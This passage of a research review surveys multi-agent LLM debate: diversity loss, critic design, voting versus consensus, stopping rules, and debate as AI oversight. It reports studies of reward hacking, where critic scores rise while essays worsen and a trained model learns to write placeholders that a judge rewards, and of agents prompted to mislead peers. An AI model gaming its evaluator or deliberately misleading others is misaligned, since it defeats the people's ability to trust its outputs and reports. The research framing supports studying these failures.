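*Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off on four creative tasks, including LiveIdeaBench, which asks for a scientific research idea based on a single keyword. Five copies of a small model answered, read one another's answers and revised their own, and then the same model picked one final answer. Nguyen and colleagues repeated each debate 15 times and compared the final answers in groups of five.

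Their main measure of variety was the Vendi score. A program turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculates how similar each pair of embeddings is. It puts the similarities in a table, K, with one row and one column for each of the G answers. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the eigenvalues of K/G, which add up to 1, then:

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

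The score is 1 if all the answers are identical and G, the number of answers, if they have nothing in common. Two answers with a similarity of 0.8 give eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.1 and a score of 1.38, so they count as 1.38 different ideas. A second measure, Div-BLEU, measures how few short phrases the answers share.

These are the results for scientific ideas with Qwen3-8B. Quality is a score out of 100 from a much larger Qwen model that took no part in the debates, and round 0 is a choice among five independent answers.

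| Rounds | Quality | Vendi score (maximum 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.2 | 2.58 |
| 1 | 69.9 | 2.54 |
| 2 | 74.0 | 2.47 |
| 3 | 75.8 | 2.43 |
| 4 | 77.3 | 2.40 |
| 5 | 78.0 | 2.38 |

Quality kept rising well past the first exchange, unlike accuracy in most debates over questions with known answers. Variety fell in every round, but slowly. If we treat the Vendi score as roughly the number of independent chances of success, and each idea has a 20% chance, raising that chance to 21.5% would make up for the score's fall from 2.58 to 2.38. The loss of variety depends on the model. Compared with a single response, two rounds of debate lowered the Vendi score for scientific ideas by about 1% with Qwen3-32B, 3% with Qwen3-8B, 9% with Gemma-3-12B and 15% with Llama-3.2-3B.

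Giving the agents different personas did not stop their answers from becoming less varied during a debate. Agents playing an economist, a psychologist, a lawyer, a doctor and a historian started with more varied answers than identical agents but lost variety at about the same rate. The greater initial variety helped the final answers, which scored 2.58, the same as with no debate.

Part of the convergence comes from the prompt, which instructs each agent to combine the best elements of the other ideas and build its new answer on that combination. Agents that follow this instruction will produce similar answers even without pressure to conform.

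Nguyen and colleagues also argue that variety among the agents within a debate is necessary for variety across debates, but this is not true in general. If all the agents in one debate settle on idea A and all those in the next settle on idea B, neither debate has any variety left, yet their results still differ. The proof assumes that when the agents within each debate converge, the debates also converge towards one another. That may happen when every debate uses the same model and judge, but it needs to be measured because it does not follow from the mathematics.

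### Keeping the agents apart

Nguyen and colleagues propose Creative-MAD as a remedy. It gives each agent one of five "cognitive lenses" (analytical, emotional, critical, analogical or practical), a way of thinking that the prompt repeats in every round. It also shows each agent only the two answers that differ most from its own, so that the agent doesn't see a majority view.

For scientific ideas, these changes raised Qwen3-8B's Vendi score from 2.47 to 3.04 but lowered quality from 74.0 to 71.5. With Gemma, the score rose from 2.44 to 3.51 and quality barely changed. The choice of which answers agents read contributed to the improvement but was not its main cause. Qwen agents with lenses scored 2.75 even when they read the two most similar answers, and 2.88 when they read two random ones. Creative-MAD also used about 30% fewer input tokens than an ordinary debate, because each agent had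 less to read.

Human readers found Creative-MAD's set of answers more varied than ordinary debate's for 35 of 40 prompts. They rated Creative-MAD's answers higher in quality for nine prompts and ordinary debate's for ten, and called the other 21 ties. Only one person judged each prompt, so this is a small pilot.

Some of the added variety was useless. One response to a question about how to carry an antique lamp using a backpack, socks, a T-shirt and bubble wrap discussed the relationship between object and container without explaining how to carry the lamp. A hypothesis could likewise sound original because of its unusual framing but make the same prediction as other hypotheses.

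Embeddings are poorly suited to detecting changes in a hypothesis's mechanism. In *Auditing Pairwise Equivalence Judgments*, Byun, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced the first cause in biological hypotheses written as causal chains. Embeddings classed only 8% of the altered hypotheses as different from the originals, while an LLM judge with detailed criteria classed 83% as different. That figure fell to 38% without the criteria and rose to 96% when the judge had to check each part of the chain. A Vendi score based on embeddings could therefore miss a change of mechanism that would call for a completely different experiment.

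### Some groups narrow more than others

How a group is organised can matter more than the number of rounds. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) had teams of agents write AI research proposals, with 50 separate discussions on each of 20 topics. Groups playing early-career researchers produced more diverse proposals (a Vendi score of 8.08) than teams playing experts from different fields (4.65). The experts' proposals were rated higher for quality, 8.50 out of 10 against 7.88, but the rater was the same model that wrote them. By the rough calculation above, if each of the early-career groups' ideas had a 20% chance of success, each of the experts' ideas would need a 32% chance to match them overall.

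Chen and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to the combination of expertise and hierarchy rather than expertise alone, because senior personas produced more variety than junior ones when all the agents had equal standing. Going from three agents to seven added little variety, raising the Vendi score only from about 3.1 to 3.3.

Within a single discussion, the spread of ideas grew over the rounds, the opposite of what Nguyen and colleagues found. The agents settled on a general direction and then explored more variations of it. A transcript can therefore look more varied as it goes on, even though fifty such discussions end with similar ideas.

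Ueda and colleagues also found that more critics, more rounds of revision and more varied personas each increased the variety of research ideas. Criticism can change the mechanism a hypothesis proposes, as Byun and colleagues' experiment shows. They gave a proposer and a critic, both running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same opening hypotheses several times. Without criticism, the reruns always produced the same mechanisms. After one round of criticism, 58–76% of the matched hypotheses from two reruns described different mechanisms. Going from one round to five added almost no change beyond the normal variation between reruns.

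Those reruns ended up different, which suggests that critics don't always push towards one safe answer. But the reruns all started from identical hypotheses, so the experiment can't show what criticism does to a varied pool. It also can't show whether the new mechanisms were any better.

### What happens when agents can test their ideas

*What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues at Meta, 2025) examines variety in agents' ideas in a setting where only the best result counts. It uses MLE-bench, a set of 75 past machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle. An agent drafts up to five initial plans, writes and runs the code, and improves the solutions that work. It earns a medal if its score would have won one in the original competition. The agents do not debate, so the study addresses the value of varied ideas, not the effect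 of criticism.

Audran-Reiss and colleagues measured variety as the entropy of the model types that agents planned to train. The entropy is −Σ q log₂ q, where q is the share of plans that use a given type. It is 2 bits when plans are split evenly among four types and 0 when they all use one type. Across 11,000 runs, agents with higher entropy won more medals (correlation 0.57). However, stronger language models also produced more varied plans, so their skill could explain both the variety and the medals. *FML-bench* (2025) found a similar association on five research tasks, with the same limitation.

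The controlled experiment is more informative. Audran-Reiss and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 on 22 competitions, ten times each, with two search methods. The normal prompt asked for varied plans that progressed from simple to complex. The altered prompt dropped these instructions and asked for similar plans. The share of competitions in which an agent considered no more than two types of model rose from 40% to 70%. The medal rate fell from 45.5% to 38.6% with one method and from 47.0% to 38.6% with the other.

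About half of that drop came from just two competitions, both on converting written text to its spoken form. The agents with similar plans kept trying to train the same model, T5, and running out of time. Agents with varied plans sometimes failed with T5 too, but they had other approaches to fall back on. Variety helped here because the agents could not always build what they planned, so this benefit may be smaller for today's much stronger coding models.

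In a further test, Audran-Reiss and colleagues removed all the features that encourage variety but did not ask for similar plans. The medal rate stayed at about 45%, and changing the randomness of the model's word choice made almost no difference. The experiment therefore shows that forcing an agent to repeat itself harms its performance, but not that an agent gains from more variety than it would produce anyway. A debate that makes ideas slightly more alike may do no harm, but one that produces five versions of the same plan probably does.

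### Varied agents in molecule design

*INDIBATOR* comes closest to testing debate itself when only the best results count. Its agents search for molecules that act on a chosen protein. Each agent's profile contains a real scientist's papers and the molecules that scientist developed. The agents propose molecules, criticise one another's proposals and vote. The score depends on the ten best molecules found so far at each point in a search of 1,000, so even hundreds of poor proposals do not lower it. A prediction program, not a laboratory, rates the molecules.

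The table shows results for two enzymes, JNK3 and GSK3β. Scores run from 0 to 1, and "groups" counts clearly different kinds of molecule.

| Set-up | JNK3 score | JNK3 groups | GSK3β score | GSK3β groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, no debate | 0.310 | – | 0.419 | – |
| Debate without profiles | 0.161 | 55 | 0.477 | 48 |
| Debate, same profile for all | 0.147 | 39 | 0.285 | 20 |
| Debate, one merged profile for all | 0.453 | 34 | 0.559 | 96 |
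| Debate, different but irrelevant profiles | 0.334 | 117 | 0.884 | 125 |
| Debate, different and relevant profiles | 0.914 | 115 | 0.942 | 182 |

Debate among identical agents had no reliable advantage over the same model without debate on three drug targets. It found worse molecules for JNK3, slightly better ones for GSK3β, and slightly worse ones for DRD2 (0.902 with debate, 0.921 without).

Giving the agents different profiles helped a great deal, but the profiles also had to contain useful knowledge. On JNK3, irrelevant profiles produced as many kinds of molecule as relevant ones but scored only 0.334. Relevant profiles may also contain molecules close to the answer, since one agent's profile included work on JNK1, a very similar enzyme. The merged profile partly controls for this by giving every agent the same pool of knowledge, though only half of it fit in the prompt. It scored 0.453.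 Dividing the knowledge among the agents seems to have helped, unless the merged profile did worse because half the knowledge was missing.

This also helps explain why extra agents with different profiles could replace extra rounds. Critique and voting still raised the varied agents' score on JNK3 from 0.630 to 0.914.

### How a proposal could over-fit its critics

A debate can also narrow the range by making each proposal safer. Suppose the easy-to-hard training hypothesis first says that easy problems teach a model steps it can reuse, and predicts a gain of at least two points across all of maths. A possible debate would go like this:

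1. The critic calls the explanation speculative, and the proposer deletes it.
2. The critic calls the two-point figure unjustified, and the proposer changes it to "a measurable gain".
3. The proposer's prompt now contains two objections to bold claims. Before the critic can make a third, the proposer limits the hypothesis to arithmetic.
4. The critic finds nothing left to fault and gives high ratings for soundness and feasibility.

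The final hypothesis, that doing easy arithmetic first may measurably improve arithmetic, is probably true and hardly worth testing. Each objection was reasonable, and the record of them was enough to steer the revisions without changing the model's weights. If many debates use the same critic and criteria, they may remove the same kinds of claims and end with similar proposals. Google's co-scientist adds recurring criticisms to its later instructions, which could make new hypotheses similarly cautious before any critic has seen them.

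No experiment has traced this whole process for research hypotheses, but there is evidence for parts of it. In Byun and colleagues' study, the proposer gave way on 61% of the critic's 332 demands and defended its position on 27%. That concession rate is high, though many of the demands may have been justified.

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) showed that a critic's ratings can rise without a real improvement. One copy of GPT-3.5 revised college application essays five times, using scores and comments from another copy acting as the critic. The critic's scores rose and then levelled off, while human readers' scores fell at the last revision. A fresh copy of the critic that saw each essay without its history gave scores close to the human readers'. When the writer and the critic saw different amounts of the history, the gap between the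 critic's scores and the human readers' was smaller and no longer statistically significant. The problem was milder with GPT-4, and nobody has repeated the test with a leading model from 2026.

Repeated revision towards one goal can also make ideas more alike, even when the goal is boldness. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), an agent revised product ideas twice to make them bolder, and this greatly reduced their variety.

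The last step, in which the proposal becomes safe, is mostly conjecture, and some results count against it. When Chen and colleagues extended discussions of AI research from five rounds to twelve in their earlier study, an LLM judge's novelty ratings rose from 7.90 to 8.27, while its workability ratings fell from 7.70 to 7.59. The debate in *Distill, Debate, Discover* is designed to narrow, and its last round allows no new research directions, but in earlier rounds the experts can propose improvements to the method, claims or evaluation. Safe ideas can also appear without debate. In tests reported in *Ground, Iterate, Trace*, the AI Scientist, a single-agent system, produced the least original ideas.

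Comparing the critic's ratings of each saved version with outside ratings would detect over-fitting. If C is the critic's rating, and H is a rating on the same scale from a second critic that has different instructions and has not seen the discussion, the over-fitting after r rounds is:

O(r) = [C(r) − C(0)] − [H(r) − H(0)]

If C rises from 5 to 8 while H rises from 5 to 6, O is 2, so two of the three points C gained came from convincing only the critic in the debate. Pan and colleagues' results suggest that even a fresh copy of the same model would detect some of this effect, although it would share the original critic's blind spots.

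This measure would miss a dull proposal that every critic likes. Scientists' overall ratings might miss it too, since those in Bao and colleagues' survey cared more about probability than novelty. A better check is to ask scientists how likely each version is to be true. If they say p, a decisive test is expected to provide this much information, in bits:

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A conclusive test is expected to yield 1 bit of information if the hypothesis has a 50% chance of being true, but 0.29 bits if it has a 95% chance. If the expected information falls from round to round while the critic's rating rises, the debate is making the proposal safer and less useful to test.

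### When losing variety is the purpose

Critics are supposed to remove bad ideas, so criticism may be working as intended when it shrinks the pool of hypotheses. *IDEAgent* (2026) notes that systems that aim only for variety tend to produce many trivial, unsound or unclear ideas, while those that aim only for quality tend to produce near-duplicates.

Suppose a team has ten hypotheses, two of which would work, and can test three. If it chooses at random, it has a 53% chance of at least one success. Now suppose a critic removes five hypotheses that would fail and, by mistake, one that would work. Four remain, one of which would work, and testing three of them at random gives a 75% chance of success, so the critic has helped despite removing half the good hypotheses. If the team could test all ten, the same critic would only have made it miss a hypothesis that works.

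This defence works when criticism removes some hypotheses and leaves the rest unchanged, but it is weaker when criticism rewrites them. Dropping six of ten hypotheses leaves four separate chances of success, whereas revising all ten until they share the same assumptions may leave little more than one. A fair evaluation would therefore record which hypotheses a debate drops, merges or makes safer, and test a sample of the dropped ones to see how many work.

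## Which debate designs keep useful criticism and limit false consensus?

The easiest safeguard, and one of the better supported, is to have agents write their proposals before they read anyone else's. Requiring evidence for objections looks promising, but so far researchers have tested it mainly in code review. Mixing models helps most when it adds a stronger one. Adding critics can make a panel reject most of the good ideas, and ending a debate as soon as the agents agree can leave a shared mistake uncorrected. Nearly all of this evidence comes from tasks with known answers.

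### Writing before reading

When agents speak in turn, the first answer can shape the rest of the debate. In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg and colleagues noticed that later agents often polished the first agent's answer instead of offering their own. They tried two remedies on StrategyQA, a set of questions such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. In All-Agents Drafting, every agent writes an answer before the discussion starts. In Collective Improvement, the agents also write first, but afterwards they communicate only by seeing one another's solutions from the previous turn.

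| Set-up | Similarity of answers | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Agents speak in turn | 0.888 | 58.3 |
| All-Agents Drafting | 0.870 | 62.8 |
| Collective Improvement | 0.845 | 65.7 |
| Agents told to be critical | 0.843 | 59.4 |
| Agents share reasons but not answers | 0.916 | 51.9 |

Similarity is measured between embeddings, and identical answers would score 1. Kaesberg and colleagues report a 3.3-point gain from All-Agents Drafting, although their averages differ by 4.5 points.

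Telling agents to be critical made their answers as varied as Collective Improvement did but raised accuracy by only about one point, so variety alone doesn't explain the gains from Collective Improvement. An agent that drafts alone has to work the problem out, while an agent told to disagree may write something different without a reason.

Independent drafting adds almost no work, because each agent writes a response in the first turn anyway. Debates that follow Du and colleagues' protocol already include it as round 0. The result is mainly a reason for caution about designs in which one agent opens and the others react.

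Reading the discussion also makes agents less likely to object. When Kaesberg and colleagues asked agents whether to challenge a final answer, those that had seen the debate did so about 10% less often overall, and 60% less often on StrategyQA. But the extra challenges from agents that had not seen it did not improve the answers, and on reasoning tasks the replacement answers were slightly worse. A reviewer that has not seen the debate may raise more objections, but someone still has to check them.

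### Voting or agreement

The same study compared seven ways of reaching a decision. In the consensus versions, agents talk until a majority, two-thirds or all of them accept one answer. In the voting versions, they talk for three turns and then choose among the proposed answers. Voting scored an average of 13.2 points higher on reasoning tasks, and consensus scored 2.8 points higher on knowledge tasks.

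The first average combines very different results. Voting beat consensus by 26.4 points on murder mysteries and 13.1 on reading comprehension, but by only 0.2 on StrategyQA. On the mysteries, consensus scored 28.4%, about the same as one agent reasoning alone. Consensus debates also averaged 1.4 rounds, compared with 3.4 for voting, so the two methods differed in debate length as well as in how the agents decided. The lead for consensus on knowledge questions is small, and on some of the tests chance could explain it.

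Kaesberg and colleagues suggest that consensus makes several agents check the same statement, which catches factual slips, while voting lets agents keep several lines of reasoning. Consensus also did better than voting on reading questions where the correct response was that the text gave no answer.

Nobody has tested whether this carries over to hypotheses. If it does, agents should have to agree on facts, such as whether a data set records the length of each problem, but should vote on hypotheses or rank them. The vote has to require agents to choose between hypotheses, because when agents could approve as many answers as they liked, they often approved all of them, and 59% of debates ended without a decision.

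### Mixing models

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so a different model might catch errors they all miss. Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, tested this on hard maths problems. They started with three copies of Llama-3.1-70B and replaced one with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The new agent was honest in one version and prompted to argue for a wrong answer in another.

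| Third agent | Changes of answer that ended wrong (%) | Final accuracy of honest agents (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Another Llama | 89 | 42 |
| Honest gpt-oss-120b | 35 | 71 |
| Misleading gpt-oss-120b | 90 | 22 |

The middle column covers the first exchange and includes changes from one wrong answer to another, so it is not a rate of harmful flips. With the honest newcomer, harmful flips rose slightly as a share of all answers, from 11.0% to 14.8%, but corrections rose from 1.3% to 27.3%.

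This experiment can't separate the benefit of adding a different model from the benefit of adding a better one, because gpt-oss-120b is much stronger at maths than Llama-3.1-70B. The 71% also appears to include gpt-oss-120b's own answers. If gpt-oss-120b solved 90% of the problems, the two Llamas would have averaged about 62%. With GPT-4.1 agents, which had less to gain from gpt-oss-120b, the share of changes that ended in a wrong answer fell only from 74% to 59%.

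The gain has to be weighed against the risk that the new agent is misleading. Judged by final accuracy, an honest agent adds 29 points and a misleading one costs 20. If q is the probability that it is misleading, adding it is worthwhile on average when:

29(1 − q) > 20q, or q < 0.59

Nilayam and colleagues apply a similar formula to the share of changes that ended wrong and get a limit of 98%. That figure is too reassuring because the share was already 89% with three Llamas. A misleading agent could raise it only slightly, even though the agent halved final accuracy.

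Including a different model can also protect a group that contains a misleading agent. When one Llama argued for wrong answers, at least one honest agent ended up wrong on 30.8% of the problems that the honest agents had all solved at the start. Replacing one honest Llama with gpt-oss-120b cut this share to 6.1%.

Other experiments suggest that the strength of the models matters more than the differences between them. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) tested teams of three models on logic puzzles in which each character always tells the truth, always lies or may do either. The teams discussed one character at a time. The accuracy of their first answers best predicted their final accuracy. Mixing models gave a modest gain when the models were strong. A second pass through the debate, a different order of discussion and visible confidence ratings had no significant effect.

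The debates raised accuracy on four-character puzzles from 17% to 69%, but Wu and colleagues did not have single agents work through the characters one by one, so that procedure may account for much of the gain.

They also found that weak models rarely corrected an error they shared with the majority. When an agent started in a majority with the wrong answer, Gemini 2.5 Flash ended with the right answer 34.4% of the time, but one of the teams' Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite agents did so only 3.6% of the time. A good critic may therefore not help a proposer that is too weak to recognise a good objection.

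Several comparisons with simpler methods are also discouraging for teams that mix different models. In *M3MAD-Bench*, most mixed teams scored between the worst and best single-model teams. In *The Cost of Consensus*, mixed teams did worse than a team made up only of their best member's model in six of eight comparisons, and they conformed about as often. Ferreira and colleagues tested 230 mixed teams of small models and found that pooling votes from different models clearly beat the best single model, but adding debate made the result slightly worse. *PACE* (2026) notes that one earlier study with a favourable result compared mixed debate only with single answers from the two models, not with a vote over several samples.

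Debate over open-ended ideas reduces variety even when the agents run on different models. Nguyen and colleagues compared this kind of debate over research ideas with choosing among independent ideas. Debate scored higher on quality (85.6 versus 79.2) but lower on variety (3.29 versus 3.41). Adding their "cognitive lenses" and restricted reading to the debate raised variety to 3.91, with quality at 84.3.

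### Too many critics

*Debate as Reward* (Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2026) measured how adding critics changes which ideas a panel accepts. The panel decides whether an AI-written research idea matches the central idea of a published paper. The researchers used its verdicts as rewards for training a model to propose ideas, so it had to be strict. With an earlier judge, the model had learned to write placeholders such as "... the answer part ..." because the judge filled in the missing idea itself and rewarded the model for it.

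The original panel had four roles: a moderator kept the discussion on topic, an analyst compared the two ideas part by part, a critic attacked the analyst's reasoning, and an evaluator made the decision. Salimi and colleagues tried different panels on 177 cases that seven experts had labelled. Precision is the share of the panel's accepted ideas that the experts also accepted. Recall is the share of the experts' accepted ideas that the panel also accepted.

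| Judge | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| One model, one response | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| Four roles without the critic | 0.897 | 0.322 |
| Four roles plus a second analyst and critic | 0.924 | 0.200 |
| Three analysts and an evaluator | 0.962 | 0.372 |
| Two analysts and an evaluator | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| Four roles without the evaluator | 1.00 | 0.033 |

At these rates, if a pool contains 100 good ideas, the panel with the extra analyst and critic accepts 20 of them and about two bad ones. A single model accepts 49 good ideas and about nine bad ones. The panel therefore keeps out about seven more bad ideas but loses 29 more good ones. That is worthwhile only if accepting a bad idea does more than four times as much damage as losing a good one.

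A strict panel might make sense in training, because a model that finds one flawed idea the judge will reward can produce thousands more like it. In research, a bad idea usually wastes one experiment, while finding a good one may be the whole purpose of the project. A panel designed for training could therefore be far too strict for choosing hypotheses.

The exact figures are uncertain. Salimi and colleagues' reported accuracy implies that only about 55 of the 177 ideas were real matches, so a recall of 0.200 means about 11 accepted ideas and a recall of 0.30 about 17. A judge that makes no mistakes in 17 acceptances could still have a true precision of about 84%. The researchers also tried more than 50 prompts on these same cases, which makes the final panel look better than it would on new ones. Because the test counts an idea as "good" only if it matches a published paper, it doesn't measure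 how the panel would treat a good idea that nobody has published.

The last row of the table is still useful for designing a debate because it shows that the panel accepted almost no ideas without an evaluator. Critics can nearly always find something wrong, so another agent should decide which objections are serious enough to reject an idea.

### Objections that need evidence

In a debate that has to end in agreement, a confident agent can win without giving a good reason. *Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026) reports this in code review, where a reviewer agent lists problems in the code and a critic agent challenges the list. The code can't be changed until the two agree on what is wrong with it. Both agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

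Qiu and Gill tested the reviewer-critic pair on 100 real code changes and measured how well its final comments matched those of human reviewers, using F1, which combines precision and recall. The pair scored 0.457, lower than a single reviewer (0.495) or two independent ones (0.503). In one case, the reviewer approved the code and the critic raised a real bug. The reviewer replied confidently without citing any code, the critic gave in, and the final review omitted the bug. In another case, the critic accepted all of the reviewer's doubtful complaints and added one of its own.

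Qiu and Gill then changed only the instructions. The critic now had to choose one of three responses:

- agree with the review
- disagree and cite code that contradicts it
- raise a concern that it can't support with code

If the critic cited code, the reviewer had to revise the complaint. If the critic only raised a concern, the reviewer had to find code that settled the matter either way. The score rose to 0.533, the highest of any method tested, without additional agents.

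This is the most direct evidence that a debate can limit false consensus and keep the criticism, but it is still fairly weak. Qiu and Gill wrote the new instructions after studying failures on this benchmark, and they give no margin of error. They also describe the false consensus through individual cases and don't report how often it happened before or after the change.

The method also requires much more computation. On 500 real software bugs, a coding agent fixed 75.2% with the reviewer and critic and 71.6% alone, but used about 4.5 times as many tokens with them. The gain was 18 bugs, few enough that chance could explain it. The criticism sometimes did harm. In one task, the reviewer asked what would happen if a user called a certain function separately, which was unrelated to the bug. The critic did not reject the question, the coding agent added an unnecessary feature, and the repair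 failed its tests. Critics of a hypothesis could cause the same problem by repeatedly asking for more conditions.

*MatHarness* (Fei, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies similar rules to research proposals. In its system for computational materials science, agents running on different models write proposals separately and then discuss them at a "round table". Every claim must cite a source or be labeled unverified. In the first round, each agent must give a reasoned verdict on every other proposal, so no agent can ignore an unpopular one. After that, an agent may speak only if it has new reasoning or evidence. A chair ends the discussion when positions converge or after a set number of rounds.

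These rules are sensible, but Fei and colleagues ran only one research project and did not test the effect of removing any rule. The best example of useful criticism in that project came after the experiments. A draft compared two copper surfaces and claimed that the difference in their shape reversed the effect of an attached molecule. An independent auditor pointed out that the surfaces also differed in how densely the molecules covered them. New calculations at matching densities showed that the draft's explanation was wrong. The objection about problem length in the easy-to-hard training example is similar.

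Many objections to a hypothesis can't cite evidence because the evidence doesn't exist yet. Agents can turn these objections into failure conditions, as in AutoResearchClaw, instead of dropping them or giving way to them.

### When to stop

Ending a debate when all the agents agree saves money, but agreement is a poor test of whether the answer is right. In *From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B debated 4,158 hard exam questions. They disagreed at first on 1,963 of them, and on 23.9% of those they all ended up agreeing on a wrong answer. The share was 34.8% in law and 12.1% in maths.

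Some designs make false consensus worse by checking only the debates that end in disagreement. In *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* (2026), a judge scores the agents' arguments on eight criteria, but if all the agents agree, the debate ends without the judge reading their arguments.

Wang and colleagues instead have each agent estimate the probability of each answer, then average the estimates. They use questions with known answers to set a threshold that the right answer meets about 95% of the time. On a new question, the system acts only if exactly one answer meets the threshold, and otherwise refers the question to a person. After the final round, the threshold was 26% in maths but only 0.3% in law, so a law question went to a person if a second answer averaged even 0.3%.

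This rule flagged 81.9% of the unanimous wrong answers, but also 31.9% of the unanimous right ones. The agents were right on 85% of the 4,020 questions that ended in unanimity. They were right on about 96% of those the rule did not flag, but a person would have to review the 39% that it did. Flagging any answer with an average probability below 95% worked almost as well.

Morandi (2026), in *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, uses a sequential test, a method that Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s to decide when there is enough data to stop collecting more. After each round, a judge gives the agents' positions a consensus score, s, between 0 and 1. Let f₁(s) be how common that score is in debates that have converged and f₀(s) how common it is in those that have not. After R rounds, the total evidence is:

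Λ = log[f₁(s₁)/f₀(s₁)] + … + log[f₁(s_R)/f₀(s_R)]

If the user accepts a 5% chance of each kind of error, the debate stops as converged when the running total Λ reaches log(0.95/0.05), or 2.94, and stops without consensus when Λ falls to −2.94. In Morandi's worked example, a first score of 0.85 adds 4.71 to Λ, so the debate ends at once as converged. A first score of 0.70 adds about 2.14, so the agents continue, and a second 0.70 brings Λ to 4.29, which ends the debate as converged. A first score of 0.20 adds −3.93, so the debate ends at once without consensus.

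Morandi tested the method with GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, this time fitting the two curves to debates that had ended in right and wrong answers. On school maths, almost every debate stopped after round 0, before the agents had read one another's answers, so the method used about four model calls per question instead of the 15 in a full debate. But a plain vote without debate took only three calls and was right 99% of the time, compared with 97% for the sequential test.

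On MMLU exam questions, 99.5% of the debates ran to the eight-round limit. The judge's average score was 0.95 when the agents were wrong and 0.93 when they were right, so its scores didn't help distinguish wrong answers from right ones. Given such weak evidence, it was correct for the test not to end the debates early, but this used 32 calls per question and was no more accurate than a vote. The curves are also uncertain, because Morandi fitted them to 40 questions per task, and models this accurate would get only two or three of the MMLU questions wrong.

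Neither method works directly on new hypotheses, because both need past debates with known outcomes. A research team that had tested many hypotheses could use its own records. Until a team has such records, a fixed limit of one or two exchanges is safer than waiting for agreement. Stopping when no agent has a new objection also makes sense, but agents with the same blind spot will run out of objections together. Keeping the best version from any round, as Sci-Mind does when it reaches its round limit, is a further safeguard.

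### A protocol for one hypothesis

These steps combine the safeguards, using the easy-to-hard training hypothesis as the example.

1. Three agents running on different models each write a hypothesis about training order without reading the others'. One proposes that easy-to-hard order will raise scores on unseen problems by two points. *Tested on questions with known answers. The results favour independent drafting but are mixed for different models.*
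2. A critic that specialises in experimental design reviews each hypothesis and labels every objection as evidence or concern. It cites data showing that the easy problems are shorter, and it raises a concern that five training runs per condition are too few. *Tested in part. Sci-Mind's automated scores favour a critic with a different goal from the proposer's, and the labels worked in code review.*
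3. The system checks whatever it can with a script or a calculation. *Tested on finished studies, where running code exposed many errors. Inferred for hypotheses.*
4. The proposer answers each objection. It must revise when the evidence holds up, but a concern alone can't make it weaken the prediction. Concerns that nobody can check become measurements or failure conditions in the plan. *Inferred.*
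5. The agents hold a second exchange only if one of them has new evidence or reasoning. The debate then ends, whether or not they agree. *Tested in part. On questions with known answers, most of the gain comes from the first exchange. Nobody has tested the rule about new evidence.*
6. An agent that took no part in the debate ranks the original and revised versions in random order and in the same format. It sees the checked objections but not the discussion. *Inferred. A separate evaluator helped in the matching task, but that evaluator read the whole debate.*
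7. The team tests the top hypothesis and, from time to time, one that the ranking rejected. *Inferred. This is the only step that shows how many good ideas the process loses.*

The critic's concern about the number of runs shows why step 3 is useful. Suppose scores vary between identical runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point gain, each condition needs about:

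n = 2 × 7.84 × (1.5/2)² ≈ 9 runs

With five runs, the chance is only slightly better than even. The critic was right, and the proposer can fix the problem by planning nine runs. Without the calculation, the proposer might have weakened the prediction instead.

With one exchange, the protocol takes ten responses: three proposals, three critiques, three revisions and a ranking. Nobody has tested the whole sequence or compared it with independent proposals that use the same amount of compute.

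## How does debate as a way to oversee AI differ?

Cooperative debate is meant to improve an answer, while oversight debate is meant to help a person judge an answer from an AI system that knows more than they do. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed oversight debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train such systems once people can no longer check their work unaided.

### A game with one winner

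Two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and training repeats it many times, rewarding the winner. Afterwards the system can answer questions without a debate because, if training has worked, its answers would survive one.

The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, honesty is the best strategy, and the judge can trust the winner even when the judge couldn't work out the answer alone.

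Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the question of where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would choose Bob. Alice then points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debaters have now narrowed the question to how long a passport takes, so the judge no longer has to compare beaches, prices and weather. If Alice had switched from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through, she would have lost, because Bali beat her original answer.

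Narrowing the question can also make a huge calculation checkable. Suppose Alice claims there are 78,498 prime numbers below a million, and Bob disagrees. Alice states how many are in each half of the range, and Bob picks the half where he thinks her count is wrong. After about 20 such steps, they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. Irving and colleagues proved that, with ideal debaters, a judge limited to fairly short calculations can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if the calculation would take far too long to run.

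### Debaters who gain nothing by agreeing

| | Cooperative debate | Oversight debate |
|---|---|---|
| Positions | Agents can revise or combine their answers | Each agent normally defends one answer throughout |
| Reward | Usually none, but the instructions often favour agreement | Winning the judge's decision |
| Who decides | The debaters, a synthesiser or a judge | A judge outside the debate, usually less capable than the debaters |
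| Success | A better final answer | A judge who picks the right answer more often |

In the original proposal, the agents choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so no agent has to lie. Most later experiments assign opposing answers, so that the judge always hears a case for the right answer and a case for a wrong one.

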